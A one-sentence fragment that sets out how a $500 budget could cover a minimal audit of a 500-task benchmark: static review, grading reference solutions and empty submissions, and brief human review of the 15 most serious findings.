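Even $500 covers a useful minimum: static review of all 500 tasks ($300), grading each reference solution and an empty submission ($50), and 10 minutes of a person's time on each of the 15 most serious findings ($150).
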